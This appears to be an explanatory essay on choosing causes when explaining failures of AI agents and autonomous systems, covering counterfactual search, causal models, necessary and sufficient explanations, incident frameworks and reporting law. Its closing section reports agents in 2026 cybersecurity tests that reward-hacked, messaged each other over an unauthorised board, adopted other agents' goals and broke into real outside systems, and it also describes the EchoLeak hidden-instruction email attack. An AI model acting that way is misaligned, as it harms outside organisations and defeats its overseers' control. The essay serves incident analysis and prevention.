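The most natural contrast case is the behaviour the overseer expected. Comparing it with the failure shows where the system departs from the overseer's understanding of it, which sometimes turns out to be wrong. For example, a manager who expected the agent to ask before acting may discover that nobody told it to. The drawback is that the expected run may never have taken place, in which case there is no log to compare with the failed one.

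The engineers can use an earlier version of the system as a contrast case by giving last month's agent the same task with the same unlabelled database. If it asks for clarification and the new agent guesses, the update changed something relevant to the failure. If both delete the data, the fault is older than the update, but the engineers learn little about where it is.

The engineers can also try a different model in the same setting. If an agent built on another company's model also deletes the data, they should look more closely at the labels and access rights. If it does not, the fault probably has something to do with the first model. But two models can differ in training data, size and much else, so the comparison rarely shows which difference was responsible.

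The most precise comparison is usually with a near-identical input to the same system. The engineers restore the database, add the label, and change nothing else. If the agent now leaves the data alone, they have found something its behaviour depends on. They will not learn whether its behaviour should depend on that, because the agent has the same tendencies in both runs.

### Computing the nearest alternative

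When inputs have many features, nobody can try every near-identical input by hand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use an optimiser to search instead. Their explanations give the input's values and nearby values that would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same.

Training a model means searching for the weights that best fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the trained weights fixed and search for a new input instead:

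arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is the alternative, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output we want. The first term grows as the output gets further from y′, and the second term, d, grows as x′ gets further from x. The number λ sets how much the first term counts. The computer finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

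To measure distance, the researchers suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of a feature is the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing a feature's change by its MAD makes the change count for less if the feature varies a lot from case to case. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

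Suppose the coding agent guesses that a database is unused when a score is above 0.5, and asks otherwise:

score = 0.2 + 0.01 × (days since the last query) − 0.1 × (connected applications)

The deleted database had gone 60 days without a query and had one connected application, so it scored 0.7. Across the company's databases, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 20 days for the time since the last query and 1 for the number of connected applications. The target score y′ is 0.5.

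There are two simple ways to lower the score by 0.2. Taking 20 days off the idle time costs a distance of 20/20 = 1. Adding two applications costs 2/1 = 2. The search therefore changes only the idle time, and it gets closer to the target as λ rises:

| λ | Days since the last query | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 42.5 | 0.525 |
| 1,000 | 40.25 | 0.5025 |

When λ is 10, any change to the input adds a penalty larger than the improvement it brings, so the input stays the same. By the time λ reaches 1,000, the engineers can see that the agent would have asked if someone had queried the database 40 days ago rather than 60.

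This answer depends on how we measure distance. If we didn't divide by the MAD, 20 days would count as 20 and two applications as 2, so the explanation would cite the applications instead.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network has 941 weights, too many for anyone to usefully read. Some of the alternatives changed the race of black students, which is evidence that race affected those predictions. The researchers warn that an alternative that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each alternative reveals only some of what the output depends on. Similarly, the 40-day explanation leaves out connected applications, although they affect the score.

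The method also requires no knowledge of how the world works, because it changes one number in the input and keeps the others fixed. A real query 40 days ago might have come from a new application, which would have changed the other number too.

### Searching a robot's causal model

*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) searches a causal model instead. A robot tries to place one cube on top of another, and sometimes the upper cube falls off. Six variables describe each attempt: how far the upper cube is off-centre in each of two directions, the drop height, the two cubes' colours, and whether the upper cube stayed on.

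The researchers first simulated 20,000 drops with random positions, heights and colours. Because these values were random, a link between height and success could not come from a hidden factor that affected both. They then divided the positions and heights into intervals and ran an algorithm that used statistical tests to find which variables depended on which. The result is a Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Arrows led from the height and both positions to success, but not from the colours.

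After a failure, the robot finds the intervals that describe its attempt. It checks every state one change away from the attempt, then every state two changes away, and so on. It stops at the first state where the network predicts success with a probability above 0.8. The explanation is the difference between that state and the failed attempt.

In one example, the robot dropped the cube from 8 cm, with the cube 2 cm too far forward. The network predicted no chance of success. The nearest good state had a drop of 3.2 to 4.5 cm and a smaller forward offset, with a predicted success rate of 85%. So the explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high and too far to the front.

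The robot needs a record of whether each past attempt succeeded, but nobody has to label the causes of the failures. It does depend heavily on its network being right. In a second task, dropping balls into containers, the algorithm could not determine the direction of four arrows, so the researchers set them by hand. Across 360 trials with two real robots, the network's predictions for cube stacking matched the real success rates with an accuracy of about 70%. Real cubes started to fall off at lower heights than simulated ones, so the robot may recommend a height that only works in simulation.

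*A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) then tests whether the changes that the search picks out prevent failures. The search runs before the cube drops, and the system moves the cube to the nearest state that should work. In 40,000 simulated attempts, 74% failed without corrections and 1.9% with them, a reduction of 97%. For towers with three added cubes, the corrections prevented about 75% of failures. Few counterfactual explanations are tested this directly, although the test used the same kind of simulation used to train the network.

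The three-cube network also predicted failure for about nine in ten of the towers that would have stood. That matters little if a correction takes one small movement, but an overseer who relied on the same predictions would get many false alarms.

The three-cube network can trace a failure to an earlier step. In one example, the robot placed the first cube too far to the left, with no immediate effect. In three real trials, the tower fell once when the robot added the second cube and twice when it added the third. A comparison of only the final drop would have missed the mistake in placing the first cube.

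### Wrong foils, ties and impossible alternatives

Explanation software usually has to infer the foil, and it can infer the wrong one. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that choosing relevant comparisons is not straightforward, and that a single alternative is little use to someone whose question was about something else. They also worry that explainers will choose misleading comparisons on purpose. For example, the team that deployed the agent could keep pointing to the labelling team, without saying anything false, by comparing failures only with runs in which the label was present. As with norms, stating the foil lets the overseer reject it.

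Ties are harder. One of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's robots dropped a cube from 5 cm, with the cube 1.5 cm off-centre. Either lowering the drop by one interval or moving the cube one interval towards the centre would have been enough. The robot reported that it had dropped the cube from too high, but only because of the order in which the search went through the variables. The network's predicted chance of success for the original drop was also 58%, so the failure may have been mostly bad luck. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, that drop would have counted as good enough.

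Three conditions tie in the deletion case, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) cannot break the tie. More than half of all runs have write access, and more than half have a label, so the MAD is zero for both conditions and the formula would divide by zero. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several alternatives when one is not enough. That is sensible, but for the deletion it means reporting all three conditions, so comparing it with the foil has not narrowed the explanation.

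The nearest alternative may also be something that could never occur. Researchers who attack image classifiers use almost the same search, looking for the smallest change to a picture that makes the system misclassify it. The changes they find are often spread over many pixels and too small for people to see. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so an overseer can learn from them that the classifier is fragile, but not what it got wrong about the original picture. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is at least as important for an alternative to be possible as it is for it to be close. Designers can build some limits into the search, such as forbidding a negative number of applications, but the limits for photographs are much harder to list.

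Sometimes the failure and the contrast case differ only by chance. Many agents choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same database may guess in one run and ask in the next. The random draw is then the only difference that meets Lipton's condition. Knowing this still helps an engineer, because she should then try to lower the rate of guessing instead of looking for something special about last night.

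### Using a normal run as the default

If the overseer names no contrast case, a normal case can often serve as one. According to research that Mittelstadt and colleagues review, people tend to ask for explanations when they notice something abnormal, and they want to know why the normal or expected event did not happen. Software can therefore compare a failure with a normal run until someone asks for a different comparison.

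The default comparison works fairly well for the original deletion. Among runs in which the data survived, the label was present in 98.9%, the agent asked in 50.5%, and write access was missing in 5.0%. Comparing the deletion with one of these runs, picked at random, will therefore nearly always turn up the label as a difference and rarely the write access. Asking and guessing are equally normal for this agent, so the comparison doesn't settle whether to cite the guess, and the overseer has to choose.

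The default comparison also tends to miss faults that have become normal. If labels were missing in 98% of runs, a randomly chosen run in which the data survived would have a label only 3.7% of the time, so the comparison would rarely show the missing label as a difference. An engineer who suspects the labels would have to choose the contrast case herself, perhaps a run from before labels routinely went missing.

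## Citing what would prevent or reproduce the failure

Overseers often know exactly what they will do with an explanation, unlike the helpful speaker in Harding and colleagues' account, who doesn't know what the listener will do with the answer. For example, an engineer wants to stop the agent from deleting anything else, while a tester wants to make it delete a copy of the database so that she can study the failure. Each can choose conditions to suit the task and check the choice by making the change and running the system again. They don't have to agree on a norm first or work out which comparison the other had in mind.

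Preventing a failure and reproducing it can require different answers. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated cars that crash into obstacles. The paper separates avoidance, finding changes that prevent a failure, from reproduction, finding conditions sufficient to make it happen again.

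### Two answers from one crash

In their main example, a car hits obstacle 6 on a track with several other obstacles. The crash still happens with only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on the track, or with only 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 from the original scene does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles alone would not cause it.

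A tester told only about obstacles 1 and 3 could not recreate the crash. If an engineer knew only about obstacles 3, 5 and 6, they might remove obstacle 3 and find that the car still crashes.

Let E be the set of all obstacles in the scene. Let crash(S) = 1 if the original crash happens when only the obstacles in S are present, and 0 otherwise. E ∖ N is the set of obstacles left after removing those in N.

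- S is a **sufficient explanation** if crash(S) = 1, and crash(S′) = 0 for every S′ that leaves out part of S.
- N is a **necessary explanation** if crash(E ∖ N) = 0, and crash(E ∖ N′) = 1 for every N′ that leaves out part of N.

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. In both cases, minimal means that no smaller subset has the same effect. One crash can have several explanations of each kind, and they can differ in size.

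A necessary explanation with one member is a condition that passes the but-for test. The definition is most useful when no single condition passes. The worse agent described earlier deletes live data if either the label is missing or it guesses, and on one night both happened. The guess scores higher on the measures of causal strength and is the better thing to fix over many nights, but without it the data would still have disappeared that night because the label was missing.

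| Agent | Reproduces the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, which needs all three conditions | {W, M, G} | {W}, {M} or {G} |
| Worse agent, leaving write access aside | {M} or {G} | {M, G} |

### How the two kinds of explanation are linked

Every set in the right-hand column of the table shares a member with every set beside it in the middle column. The same is true in the car example, where {1, 3} shares obstacle 3 with {3, 5, 6} and obstacle 1 with {1, 5, 6}. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set.

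The pattern must hold if adding an obstacle never prevents a crash. Suppose removing N prevents the crash, but N shares no obstacle with some sufficient explanation S. Removing N then leaves all of S on the track. S is enough to cause a crash, and the other remaining obstacles cannot prevent it, so the car still crashes. This contradicts the assumption that removing N prevents the crash, so N and S must overlap.

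Conversely, if we remove at least one member of every sufficient explanation, the crash cannot happen. If it still happened, the remaining obstacles would contain a smallest group that causes it, and that group would be a sufficient explanation we had left intact. This half of the argument works even if some obstacles can prevent the crash.

An engineer with a complete list of sufficient explanations can therefore work out the necessary ones on paper. If {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are the only two for this crash, and adding an obstacle never prevents the crash, then the minimal ways to prevent it are to remove both 1 and 3, to remove 5, or to remove 6.

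*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the same link for classifiers, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces it to older work on diagnosing faulty systems. In a small example from *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), keeping features 1 and 2 unchanged, or feature 3 alone, guarantees that a classifier's output stays the same. The smallest sets of features whose values can be changed to alter the output are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

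The classifier version needs no assumption about rescues because its definition of "sufficient" is stricter. The chosen features must guarantee the output whatever values the others take, so fixing more features cannot undo the guarantee. The driving version, by contrast, tests a set of obstacles only with all the others removed.

That difference matters because an obstacle sometimes prevents a crash. For example, a crate just past a bend is enough to cause a crash by itself because the car sees it too late. A cone before the bend makes the car swing left and miss the crate, but a barrel on the left then forces it back into the crate. Removing the barrel prevents this crash, so the barrel is a necessary explanation by itself. The only sufficient explanation is the crate, so a tester who listed every way to reproduce the crash would leave out the barrel.

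Software engineers face a similar problem with delta debugging, which shortens a failing input by deleting pieces as long as the program still fails. *SkillReducer* (2026) describes the method as one for monotone tests, which here means that adding pieces to a failing input never makes it pass.

The shortened input may also fail for a different reason than the original. In an example from *SEDCoT* (2026), a program has one fault that makes it crash on "abc" and another that makes it crash on "ab". Delta debugging shortens "abc" to "ab", and the engineers study the wrong fault. *SEDCoT*, a system that translates old COBOL programs, therefore tries to repair a fault using the full input and shortens the input only in the last round.

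In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) suggest sorting car crashes by the obstacle the car hits. In one of their scenes, the car still crashed after they removed the second obstacle, but it was a different crash. A tester trying to reproduce the original failure should reject that result, because reproduction requires the same failure. An engineer trying to prevent failure should reject it too, because the car still crashed.

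### Searching for a necessary explanation

A scene with 19 obstacles has 524,288 possible subsets, and testing each one takes a simulated drive. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search with the degree of responsibility, the measure on which all three conditions in the deletion case scored 1.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduces the measure with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of his voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, so a score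 does not determine who deserves moral blame.

For the car, an obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each score 1/2, because the engineer has to remove both. Computing exact scores would require the explanations that the search is trying to find, so the algorithm estimates them:

1. List the obstacles that the car's sensors picked up and that somebody could move.
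2. Remove random groups of them from the original scene, and simulate a drive for each group.
3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any group that contains a smaller successful one.
4. Score each obstacle 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it, or 0 if no group does.
5. Remove the highest-scoring obstacle from the original scene, then the top two, and so on, until the outcome changes.
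6. Search within the removed obstacles for a smaller set that also works.

Poor estimates slow the search, but the search still finds a necessary explanation if removing every obstacle on the list would prevent the crash. That is a safe assumption when the list includes the obstacle that the car hit. In the experiments, the search was not allowed to move that obstacle, so the assumption is stronger because the car must be able to avoid it on an otherwise empty track.

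### What the experiments found

The researchers generated 100 crashes on each of 15 tracks, 12 in the LiteRacer simulator and three in the MetaDrive simulator. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, and a neural network drove the car.

The first experiment compared how many simulated drives two methods needed to find a necessary explanation. The comparison method tried each obstacle alone, then every pair, and so on. The guided search, which used 50 random removals to estimate responsibility, needed fewer drives for every track and number of obstacles. The reduction ranged from about 5% to 78% and was generally smaller in MetaDrive. Some searches were still long. On one narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the guided search took 2,305 drives and the comparison method took 3,169.

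A second experiment used the explanations to find a similar scene in which the car does not crash. The method used a third of its drives to find necessary explanations and the rest to shift only the obstacles in those explanations. The experiment compared it with shifting obstacles at random and with DeCaF, a tool from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026). DeCaF learns from earlier tests which inputs are likely to pass, then searches for a passing input close to the one that failed. In that paper's evaluation on three simulated vehicle systems, DeCaF's best version repaired 82% of failing tests on average.

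In LiteRacer, random shifting found a safe scene for every crash, and so did the method based on necessary explanations. MetaDrive was harder. With a limit of 100 drives, the average success rates were:

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Straight | 74% | 27% | 38% |
| Mixed | 80% | 54% | 60% |

Doubling the limit raised the rates on the straight track to 80%, 36% and 44%. Random shifts occasionally did better than the new method. On the curved track with 18 obstacles and 300 drives, random shifts found a safe scene for 90% of crashes and the new method found one for 85%, a difference of one crash in 20.

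The new method also changed the scenes less. With 400 drives, and counting only crashes that all three methods could repair, its safe scenes were on average closest to the originals in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. On a long, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original was 0.34 for the new method, 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random shifts. It also took little extra time. On a short, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the new method and random shifts both took about 8 minutes, while DeCaF took 15.

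These results are good evidence that a computer can use necessary explanations to direct its search for a small repair. In LiteRacer, random changes always led to some repair, so the explanations' only advantage was that they led to smaller ones. No person used the explanations, so the experiments don't show whether an engineer would repair more failures with them.

### What the method can and cannot name

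The method needs a simulator that can replay the failure, a list of elements that somebody could remove, and a rule for deciding when the outcome has changed. It does not require access to the controller's internals, so it works even if a company keeps its neural network secret. But it can identify only elements on the list, and in these experiments the list contained only obstacles.

Elimelech and colleagues leave the shape and width of the track off the list, partly because there can be no drive without a track. They hold these features fixed and treat them as an unstated part of every explanation. They also exclude obstacles that the car had not yet observed when it crashed, since those could not have affected its steering.

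The list also omits the network's training, its design and the task it was trained to do. Yet the most useful fact about a crash may be that the network never saw two obstacles so close together during training. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in DeCaF, which they designed for situations where changing the system itself is impractical because of cost, lack of access or the need to keep it running.

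For the deleted database, a list of removable elements would probably include the write access and the missing label, which is removed by adding a label. The list would leave out the guess, which happens inside the agent, even though the guess passes the but-for test as easily as the others. Selecting causes by abnormality could also miss the guess if no rule forbade guessing.

Engineers can extend the list if they can edit more of the system. They could treat each sentence of the agent's instructions as an element, delete one, and run the agent again. Testing training data this way would take far more computation, because each removal would require retraining the model.

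Randomness also makes it harder to tell which changes prevent the failure. Elimelech and colleagues assume that only the environment varies between drives, so the same scene always gives the same result. But the coding agent guesses in only half of its runs. If the engineers change something irrelevant, such as the name of the database, and run the agent once more, there is a 50% chance that the data will survive and the name will seem to have mattered. If they run it five times, the chance that the data will survive every time falls to about 3%. They could also make the agent less random during the search. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which looks for the phrases that make language models refuse harmless requests, does this by having the model always choose its most likely next word.

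### Choosing among changes that would all work

An engineer who asks only what would have prevented the deletion gets W, M and G, the same list that the but-for test gave her at the start, so the question hasn't narrowed her list.

Yaacov and colleagues meet the same problem in their own example. They note that removing obstacle 6, which the car hit, would clearly prevent the crash, but they dismiss this explanation as uninteresting. Their measure gives obstacle 6 a responsibility of 1 and obstacles 1 and 3 only 1/2 each. Because the explanation they dismiss gets the higher score, they need a separate judgment about which repairs are worth considering.

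Engineers have to make that judgment by considering what each repair would cost, whether they control it, and what side effects it would have. They could give each condition a penalty for changing it and choose the necessary explanation with the lowest total. The ban on moving the obstacle that the car hit is a crude version of this, since it gives one repair an infinite penalty.

For the database, fixing the labels would have the fewest side effects, since it would change the fewest runs. If another team owns the labels and refuses to help, the best repair available may be to make the agent always ask, even though nearly all of its extra questions would be unnecessary. The choice of repair depends on who wants the explanation, but it rests on facts about budgets and permissions that the engineers can state and check.

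A more serious objection is that the easiest way to prevent one failure may leave the underlying fault in place. Here, the easiest repair is for the engineers to restore the database that the agent deleted and label it. The label would have prevented the failure, so it meets the definition. But if the company has 40 unlabelled databases and the agent visits them equally often, labelling one reduces the rate of deletions only from 0.95% of runs to about 0.93%.

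Zhou and colleagues' repairs have the same weakness. One model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process but agreed when the request used "terminate" instead. Rewriting only the triggering phrase ended the refusal in about 52% of cases on one set of harmless requests and 86% on another. The researchers deliberately leave the model unchanged so that it keeps refusing dangerous requests, which means the next person who types "kill" may get the same refusal.

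Defenders of this approach can reply that an overseer who cares about future failures should ask for a change that prevents those too. Sufficient explanations provide test cases for such a change. Yaacov and colleagues suggest keeping the obstacles that reproduce a crash and varying the others to produce more crashes of the same type. The database engineers could set up many test databases without labels and give the agent write access to all of them. Labeling the original database would not protect these, but teaching the agent to ask would.

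## Reporting every contributing condition

One practical reason to ask for the whole list of causes is that a repair that stops one deletion may leave the next one possible. Mill, who called people's selections among causes capricious, had a more principled reason, which *Cause and Norm* quotes. He started from the idea that an effect invariably follows its cause. A single condition hardly ever meets that standard, because the effect needs other conditions as well. "The real cause, is the whole of these antecedents," Mill concluded, adding that we have no right to call one of them alone the cause.

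The deletion case fits his argument. None of the three conditions is always followed by a deletion, but all three together are.

Lewis dismissed selection more briefly, writing that he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one of an event's many causes as "the" cause. The philosopher Ned Hall accepts that a complete inventory of a forest fire's causes must include the oxygen and the dry wood. Hitchcock and Knobe agree that all causes are equal in a description of how a system works, but reply that people can't learn from such a description which cause to change.

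The best reason to give an overseer the whole list is that whoever shortens it may be wrong about what matters, or may benefit from leaving something out. An engineer who hears about all three conditions can still focus on the label, but if she hears only about the label, she has no way to learn about the guess.

Nobody can report every condition, since the list would have to include even the electricity that kept the database running. In practice, a complete report covers every condition in the investigators' model of the event, so its contents depend heavily on where they thought to look. Accident investigators in aviation and industry have worked for decades on the problem of deciding where to look.

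### Accidents with many causes

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots and nurses. Others are latent conditions, such as a poor design or too few staff, which managers or designers may have created years earlier. The active failure usually comes last and is easiest to see. If an explanation reports only that failure, the latent conditions remain and can contribute to another accident.

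The aviation industry sorts causes similarly with its Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. The system's four levels are organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

When no single repair is perfect, engineers can prevent more failures if they know about every contributing condition. In the deletion case, the rate of deletions is the product of the three conditions' frequencies. If the engineers hear only about the label and halve the rate of missing labels, deletions fall from 0.95% of runs to 0.475%. If they hear about all three conditions and halve the frequency of each, deletions fall to about 0.12%, an eighth of the original rate.

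That calculation assumes the three conditions are independent. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that such conditions are often not independent in real organisations, because the same pressure can weaken several defences at once. For example, a company that cuts its operations team may end up with fewer labels, looser access rights and nobody free to answer an agent's questions.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Designers, managers, operators and regulators all have to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident means their control was inadequate, even if every component worked as designed. Investigators should therefore ask what each of these people was supposed to prevent, what they knew, and why their decisions made sense to them at the time.

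Leveson is also a prominent critic of the search for a "root cause". Investigators can always trace a chain of causes further back. Perhaps the agent guessed because nobody had told it to ask, and nobody had told it because the team was rushing to meet a delivery date that a manager had promised. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and Leveson argues that where they stop is often arbitrary. They may stop at a familiar kind of event, at one they know how to fix, or at an operator who is convenient to blame. Once they call something the root cause, the company may fix it and consider the matter closed.

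The systems approach takes longer, and its conclusions are harder to test. The engineers can test the effect of the missing label by restoring it and running the agent again, but they can't test the effect of the company cutting its operations team that way.

### What report forms and laws ask about causes

Ezell and colleagues apply this tradition to AI agents. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

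- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the methods used to train it, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools).
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use of the agent, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access to tools, or false or missing information.
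- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in the way the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a human.

In the deletion case, the write access and the missing label are contextual factors, and the guess is a cognitive error. Engineers using the framework would also look for a system factor, which is missing from their list of three conditions. For example, training might have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks without asking questions.

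A failure may have no single cause. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial but may have produced the flattery in combination. Testing each change alone could have missed their combined effect.

A complete list also requires information that outsiders rarely have. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. The flaw allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public sources identified the email as a contextual factor and the lack of effective filters as a system factor. They did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests or had distinguished them and followed the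 hidden instructions anyway. Those two errors may need different repairs.

Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep full logs, records of changes to the system, and details of the tools an agent used, and to share them with investigators on request. The incident report could contain redacted logs, because full logs often include private data.

Official forms vary in how much they ask about causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches. The European Commission's form asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD's framework asks whether something was a direct cause or a contributing factor, offers categories such as human error and overreliance, and covers failures in the data, the model and the wider system. CSET, a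 research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes detailed categories from the start. A reporter could easily answer the Commission's second question with one condition, while the OECD's categories encourage listing several.

The legal duties are narrower than these forms might suggest:

- Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from The National Law Review (2026), reports that the EU has moved its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 will probably have little to apply to before then.
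- The AI Act's separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Ezell and colleagues describe a draft code of practice for these providers that asks for the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis. At the time they wrote, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law asks for a short, plain description of the incident and does not specifically ask for its causes.
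- New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Neither the European nor the Californian definition clearly covers an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test and injures nobody. This happened several times in 2026, and the companies involved probably had considerable freedom to choose which causes to report.

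### How companies explained the 2026 intrusions

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, developers find out what a model can do by asking it, often without its usual safeguards, to attack a simulated target.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report, gives the fullest list of causes. It describes four patterns in the models' behaviour:

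- reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents
- the adoption of goals from other agents

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These impossible tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI presents this only as a possible contribution to the incident.

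OpenAI is more definite about missing safeguards. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that normally surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The software around the test contained previously unknown flaws. In late May, a team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

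Most of what OpenAI leaves in the background concerns its own decisions. It explains that it reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it doesn't explain in the summary why its monitoring didn't cover these tests. OpenAI was still reviewing why it had responded so poorly to the early signs. Leveson would want an investigator to ask these questions.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They mainly add an account of what the agents were trying to do. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software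 accept it. OpenAI adds that many agents expected the software to check how they had found each answer. It did not, so their efforts did not raise their scores.

The investigators' brief also limited which causes they could find. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while the web version of Wijk and colleagues' report gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods begin after the first warnings in May. METR has since called for independent root cause investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would need to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data. Ideally, developers would also remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes, which would be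 a but-for test of the training.

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, had built the test environments. Because of a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies, Anthropic's Claude models had internet access even though they had been told they did not. Their instructions also set no limits on where they could search for their target. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests more closely.

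Anthropic also ranked the items on this list. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Its main reason was that the models had treated the real systems as part of the simulation.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and changed its mind about the ranking. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from several points in its log and edited the evidence available to it. Clearer signs that the network was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed the targets were simulated, weakening the evidence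 for that belief should have had more effect. Anthropic also regretted inferring what the models believed from their written reasoning alone. It searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause.

The July account was still right that the open connection mattered. Anthropic maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated, so the connection passes the but-for test. Anthropic later changed how much importance it gave to the models' behaviour.

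The testing company, Irregular, names the internet access and one other condition in its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had invented a company name for the simulated target and overlooked that it matched a real web domain. Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it.

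That argument shows that many models were capable of the attack, but not why they attempted it. Irregular itself reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. If those runs also had internet access, the open connection does not explain why models left the simulation in only a few, and some other difference must. In four of Anthropic's runs, for example, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real one.

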